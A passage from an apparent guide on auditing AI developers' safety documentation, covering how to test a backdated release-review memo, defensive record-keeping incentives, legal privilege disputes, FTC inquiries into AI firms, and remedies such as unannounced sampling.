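By this stage the auditor knows which points need an explanation. For Model R, the auditor should interview the reviewer, the manager who approved the release, anyone the memo names, and the employee who wrote the sentence about the review in the system card. The interviews should be separate, preferably on the same day so the interviewees have less chance to compare answers. Each person should first describe the review without the memo in front of them.

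An auditor can usefully ask about things the memo leaves out, such as who disagreed, what the reviewer did straight afterwards, or what the manager wanted changed. Someone who has only read the memo will struggle to answer. A true answer often leads to another record, such as a ticket for a change the manager requested.

Small disagreements about a meeting are normal after six months. If the manager remembers it being before lunch and the reviewer remembers it being in the afternoon, both may be honest. The auditor should be more concerned if two people use the same unusual phrases as the memo, although they may just have reread it to prepare. If the memo lists someone as present who was on leave that day, that is a stronger sign that the writer invented something.

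The auditor should interview junior staff as well, because they often prepare the documents. The KPMG tribunal held that the instructions given to the junior auditor "would have raised questions in anyone's mind" and that he should have asked about them. Junior staff who had doubts about an instruction may tell an auditor if the manager who gave it is not in the room.

### The evaluation of 20 March

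The Model R memo fails the content test. It is dated 10 March, but it gives the score from a repeat of the cybersecurity test that the evaluation log dates to 20 March, eight days after the release. A wrong clock is unlikely to explain this, because the log's weekly anchors show that the entry was missing at 00:00 on 16 March and present a week later. The first saved version of the memo is from 3 September, so somebody finished the present text between 20 March and 3 September. It therefore cannot be the document that the policy required before the release.

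The reviewer may still have written most of the memo on 10 March and added the new score later. Or they may have reconstructed the memo from genuine notes and entered the date of the review in the date field. The auditor should ask the company not to correct the memo, then ask the reviewer how and when they wrote it before pointing out the score. If the reviewer says "I wrote it up in September from my notes", the auditor should check this by asking for the notes and looking in the April backup for an earlier version.

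A late memo settles only whether the company had the required record. The auditor still has to determine separately whether the company carried out the review and whether anybody tried to deceive the auditor, so an accusation at this point would be premature.

| What the auditor finds | Record before release | Review before release | Deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The April backup has the same memo without the 20 March score | Not shown, since April is after the release | Possible, but needs support from March | No sign of it, although somebody updated the memo without saying so |
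| Access logs and notes from 10 March support a review, and the reviewer readily says the memo is from September | Missing | Likely | Unlikely, if the wrong date was a mistake |
| The same logs and notes exist, but the reviewer insists on having written the whole memo on 10 March | Missing | Likely | Likely, unless the reviewer is confused about which document the auditor means |
| Nobody opened the results before the release, and staff still claim that a review took place | Missing | Unlikely | Likely, if they knew the claim was false |

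BNFL gave a German customer a false record of a check that was probably genuine. According to BNFL's account, which a minister gave to Parliament (Hansard, 2000), somebody accidentally deleted the manual measurements for one lot of pellets in 1996, after staff had confirmed them as acceptable. Workers filled the gap with data from another lot. Inspectors considered the fuel safe, and it had performed satisfactorily in the reactor since 1997, but the customer shut the reactor down and replaced the fuel. An honest late entry would have said that the measurements were lost and that the lot had already been accepted.

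The KPMG tribunal made similar distinctions. It found that the Carillion minutes misled inspectors about when staff had created them, but did not find a further allegation about their content proved. In a separate working paper, one employee had falsely claimed that certain audit work had taken place. The tribunal found that four people had been dishonest over the minutes, and that the junior auditor had acted without integrity but not dishonestly.

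Failing to mention that a record was written late can itself be misconduct. In another KPMG case, a partner wrote a note of a crucial meeting about 13 months afterwards, for an investigation by the Pensions Regulator. According to the FRC's *Publication of the report of the Disciplinary Tribunal following sanctions against KPMG* (2021), neither he nor the firm pointed out when he had written it, and the tribunal treated this as a serious failure to cooperate.

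If the answers about the Model R memo suggest deceit, the auditor should report this to the board committee that receives audit findings, bypassing the managers who supplied the file. The auditor should also examine the memos from the company's other releases, starting with those by the same reviewer and those that first appeared on the platform after 1 September. The auditor can no longer use the release team's documents to support a finding unless evidence outside the team's control backs them up. If the reviewer gives a straightforward explanation and the March records support it, the auditor can report that the review probably took place and that the company broke its rule on documenting it.

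## How audits change what companies write down

If the reviewer of Model R did the review in March but wrote the memo in September, a likely reason is that somebody asked for it. The company's policy required a careful review, but an auditor who arrives six months later can check what is in the file far more easily than how careful the review was. Staff who expect an audit know this, and it affects what they write long before the auditor comes. *Defensive documentation* means records that people shape mainly to protect themselves or their company from later criticism.

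### Why effort moves from the review to the record

In the days before a release, a reviewer has to divide time between reading the model's answers and writing about them. Auditors can credit the written work, but they can credit the reading only if it leaves a record, so a reviewer who wants the company to pass has a reason to read less and write more.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. Teachers who earn bonuses for test scores, for example, may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured task is essential and the worker will do some of it without a bonus, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage.

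In a simplified version, a reviewer spends r hours reviewing and d hours writing. An hour of review is worth a to the reviewer, from professional pride or a wish to prevent harm. An hour of writing is worth b, from credit in the audit. The cost of the work is ½(r² + d²) + γrd, where γ shows how far the two tasks get in each other's way. The reviewer stops when another hour would cost more than it is worth, which gives:

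r = (a − γb) ÷ (1 − γ²) and d = (b − γa) ÷ (1 − γ²)

The table uses invented figures, with a fixed at 10.

| Reward for writing (b) | Review hours if the tasks compete (γ = 0.5) | Writing hours if the tasks compete | Review hours if writing helps (γ = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 12.1 |
| 14 | 4 | 12 | 13.3 |

When writing competes with review, raising the reward for writing from 5 to 14 cuts the review from ten hours to four. The reviewer works longer in total and produces a much thicker file, so an auditor who sees only the file would think the company had become more careful. When writing helps the review, the same change lengthens it. Much of the disagreement about audits is about which case applies, which depends on the sign of γ. The sign probably varies with the kind of record, because explaining why a result is acceptable forces the reviewer to think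 about it, while copying scores from the log into a form just takes time.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. Assigning a minute-taker to a release review would divide the work this way, but the minute-taker would need to know enough biology to notice which remark mattered.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), a book mostly about Britain, the accounting professor Michael Power argued more broadly that auditors can rarely watch the work itself, so organisations build systems that leave evidence, and auditors check the systems. He thought this could go wrong if staff kept the audit paperwork separate from the real work, or if a good audit became the aim of the work. At an AI developer, separate paperwork might mean that an assistant completes a release form after each launch while staff argue about risk in a chat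 channel. The auditor should then read the channel. If completing the form has become the aim, staff may not have discussed the risk at all. Power did not measure how much effort audits divert, so his book does not show whether a particular form does more harm than good.

### More paper and safer wording

The easiest way for a company to respond to an audit is to write more. Each extra document may be accurate, but the auditor's time is limited, and a one-line doubt is easier to miss in a 300-page file than in a two-page memo. The auditor can ask the manager who approved the release which documents they opened beforehand, and start with those.

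Staff can also choose wording that nobody could later prove false. Suppose a memo states only that "the team considered the relevant risks and identified no concerns that would prevent release". That would be true after a week's work or a five-minute call. If the sentence appears in 90% of memos when there was a proper review and 85% when there was not, an auditor who thought a proper review was 70% likely should raise that estimate only to 71% after reading it. A company whose lawyers replace every specific statement with one like this has fewer statements to defend, but its memos do little to prove that it did the work.

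### Calls, deleted messages and lawyers

A company can also write less. Staff may discuss a worrying result by phone, or use an app that deletes messages after a day. Some call because it is quicker, and others because it leaves nothing for an outsider to read.

This makes a missing record weaker evidence for an auditor. In the earlier example, reviewers nearly always wrote memos, so a missing memo lowered the probability that a review had happened from 70% to 23%. Suppose instead that reviewers write a memo after only 40% of reviews, and that a memo exists 10% of the time when there was no review. A missing memo then lowers the probability only to 61%, although the auditor can still report it as a breach of the policy.

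When a company sends a discussion through its lawyers, a record exists but the auditor may not be able to see it. In US law, *attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary safety review does not by itself bring it under the privilege, but an auditor who has no right to read the email will find it hard to tell whether it is privileged. Even METR's team at Anthropic cannot see privileged information. The auditor can still ask for a list of the withheld documents with their dates, authors and general subjects. If a list made in March included a review memo of 10 March, it would help the auditor date the memo without reading it.

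#### Meta's research on teenagers

Lawyers' advice can affect what researchers write, as a court dispute over Meta shows. The District of Columbia sued Meta, which owns Instagram, over harm to teenage users. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled on four documents that the company had handed over and then claimed back as privileged. They dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, researchers in two of the documents relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew of teenage users' "developmental vulnerability" and that government investigators might have used. Another document described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk of litigation.

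Williams applied the *crime-fraud exception*, under which privilege does not protect advice that a client used to further a crime, a fraud or comparable misconduct. She found probable cause, which is a low standard, and noted that she was not deciding whether Meta had in fact acted on the advice in that way. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

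Two California judges considered the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, summarises both decisions. The federal judge received sworn statements from the employees and found that versions of the research from before and after the legal advice still existed. The state judge held that lawyers may advise on the direction of future research and on whether to publish findings, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

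On 16 July 2026 the District's highest court declined to overturn Williams's ruling. Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reports that the court held Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to relief. Because that test is demanding, the refusal does not mean the higher court would have ruled as she did.

The dispute over Meta's use of privilege continued on 22 September, when a federal judge in California ordered the company to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents (Atkins 2026, *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). The plaintiffs' lawyers had alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand for withheld documents.

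An auditor who suspects that lawyers have softened a study can ask for every version of it. But if a lawyer talks a researcher out of starting a study, there are no versions to compare, and the only trace may be a message like the ones Meta tried to withhold. An auditor of an AI developer should therefore also ask which tests staff proposed but never ran.

### Repairs before the auditor arrives

Staff who get notice of an audit know when somebody will read the file, and sometimes which part of it. In 2019 KPMG's US firm agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission $50 million to settle charges over past audit work. Its staff had obtained stolen information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and altered the working papers before the inspectors saw them.

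Repairs like these make the auditor's sample unrepresentative. If staff know that the auditor will read the files for three of 12 releases, they need to repair only those three. The auditor may then find three good files and wrongly conclude that the other nine are equally good.

Staff can have honest reasons to change records after learning of an audit. For example, a manager may find a genuine memo in the wrong folder and move it. The auditor can accept such changes if staff list what they moved, added or corrected after the notice and keep the earlier versions.

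### Safety statements and the FTC

AI developers now also have to consider how an investigator might use their records. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that on 30 September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed an investigation of leading AI companies. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

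On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported the same day that Anthropic had told prospective investors the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By 4 November the agency had announced no formal action against either company.

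The consultant Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* why such an investigation could turn safety statements into evidence. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. Brinsa thinks words such as "sandboxed" or "monitored" could count as testable claims in a sales presentation, though not in every context.

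Suppose the FTC treated the sentence about the biology review in Model R's system card as a claim of this kind. It could ask what evidence the company held on 12 March, and a memo written in September would not help. The company's lawyers might then insist on a finished memo before the next release, which would improve both the record and the claim. They might instead change the sentence to "We take a rigorous approach to biological risk", which nobody could test. The FTC's rule gives the company a reason to do either, and rewording the sentence takes less work.

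The FTC's investigation also includes METR, and the agency plans to send demands to outside AI organisations. An evaluator that expects a regulator to read its notes might write fewer of them, and a developer might show the evaluator less. But an evaluator's notes made at the time would be valuable evidence because the developer could not edit them.

### Who controls an evaluator's report

Incentives can also affect an evaluator's published report, and the developer may have a say in its wording. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published on 13 October 2026, cites two people familiar with talks between the evaluators and the companies, who said that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should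 be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

Both companies disputed the account in part. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text, that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether there were major redactions.

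Companies reasonably fear that evaluators with access to unreleased models will pass trade secrets to rivals. But information that a company considers secret can also be what a reader needs to judge the risk. If the company can remove criticism from a report, a report without criticism is weak evidence that the evaluators had none. Marking each redaction and describing its subject would at least show readers where to be cautious.

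Evaluators may also hold back without being told to. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. An auditor who relies on such a report should ask for the draft written before the company commented.

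### Evidence that scrutiny improves the work

The case for audits is that people often do better work when they expect somebody to check it. Phillip Lamoreaux tested this in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016). He compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that did not let the PCAOB inspect local firms. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls. The two groups did not differ in this way before inspections began. The warnings are documents too, but clients dislike them, so an auditor has little reason to issue them just to improve a file.

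*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) measured deaths, which do not depend on how staff write up their work. It compared patients admitted in weeks when inspectors visited without warning with those admitted in the weeks before and after. About 7.03% of the first group died within 30 days, against 7.21% of the second. The difference was small, though larger at major teaching hospitals, and it disappeared when the inspectors left. Staff therefore seem to have given better care only while they were being watched.

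Self-protective records can also be true. A reviewer who fears blame might write, "I asked for the toxin results on 10 March and had not received them when the release was approved." That sentence protects the reviewer, but it may also be the most useful one in the file. In *Palmer v. Hoffman*, the Court upheld the exclusion of the engineer's statement because of its purpose and did not find it false. The auditor should ask whom the record protects, and from whom. A note that protects a reviewer from the company is often evidence against the company's interest, unlike a memo that protects the company from its auditor.

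Lawyers' editing can also make a record more accurate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that lawyers routinely flag drafts that present one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion, and advise writers to say when they are giving an opinion. If a reviewer has seen two failures, "I suspect the filter misses some toxins" is more accurate than "the filter doesn't work." But the advice does harm if it leads the reviewer to leave out the two failures.

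### Changing the incentives

Some remedies record work automatically, so staff have less to write. Testing software can save every answer, and the approval system can record which results the manager opened, so the reviewer does not have to spend hours proving that the work took place. Tamper-evident logs then make these records hard to change without detection. Automatic recording works less well for discussion. If a company records every meeting, staff may have their frank conversations elsewhere, so it should probably record only the decisions and the reasons for them.

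A short deadline leaves less time to invent a record, as the two-day reporting rule did for stock options. Release software can enforce a deadline for safety memos by blocking a model's release until the memo is on file. But a rushed reviewer may paste in the standard sentence, so the form should ask for something that only a person who had read the results could supply, such as the most worrying answer and why it did not stop the release.

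Unannounced sampling removes the chance to prepare. Suppose four of a company's 12 releases in a year have no memo. An auditor who picks three releases at random and asks to see the files within the hour has about a 75% chance of finding at least one of the gaps:

1 − C(8, 3) ÷ C(12, 3) = 1 − 56/220 ≈ 0.75

If staff learn two weeks ahead which three files the auditor will check, they can repair those files, and the auditor's chance of finding a problem may fall close to zero. Without notice, the company's only safe course is to keep all 12 in order. The selection must stay secret, as the KPMG case shows, and the auditor needs direct access to the files, because a company that fetches them can delay handing them over.

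Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine periodic assessments with reviews after major releases or incidents, and with automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. They also argue that auditors should set their own criteria rather than just confirm the approach the company chose. That makes it harder for staff to learn which documents will satisfy an auditor.

Retention rules address disappearing messages. In October 2026 the FTC sent orders to nine companies for a separate study of personalised pricing. The orders define documents to include chats, texts, content on employees' own devices and exchanges with AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. A developer could adopt the same definition for anything that bears on a release. Keeping everything indefinitely would be costly and intrusive,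 and would give staff another reason to phone each other instead of writing. A fixed period that covers at least one full audit cycle is a reasonable compromise. If someone turns on automatic deletion after the company hears of an audit, the auditor should treat that as a warning sign.

Companies also need to make sure reviewers lose less by admitting a record is late than by backdating it. Suppose a reviewer who files a late memo loses an $8,000 bonus. Backdating the memo carries a 5% chance of losing a job worth $100,000 to the reviewer, an expected loss of $5,000, so a reviewer who thinks only of money will backdate it. If openly late entries carry no penalty, honesty is the better financial choice even if the company rarely catches forgeries. The company should still count late entries and report the total to the board, because reviewers who face no consequence may stop trying to be on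 time.

Recorded dissent is harder to protect. An investigator can later use a written objection that a manager overruled as evidence that the company knew of the problem, so the manager has a reason to ask staff to raise doubts by phone. A company can forbid retaliation and require the manager to answer each written objection before approving the release, so that the file records the decision as well as the warning. If 30 release files contain no objections, the auditor should ask staff privately whether they feel able to make them. Company policy cannot stop a court or the FTC from using an objection. Only legislators could limit that use, and the public would then lose some of the best evidence of what a company knew.

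All these remedies depend on an auditor willing to use them. The policy analyst Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, warns that auditors whom developers choose will compete on speed and cost, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could assign auditors at random, but Scholl notes that this would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and their auditors. Without such rules, an auditor who arrives unannounced and asks for every version of a memo may lose the contract to one who accepts the file as it is.
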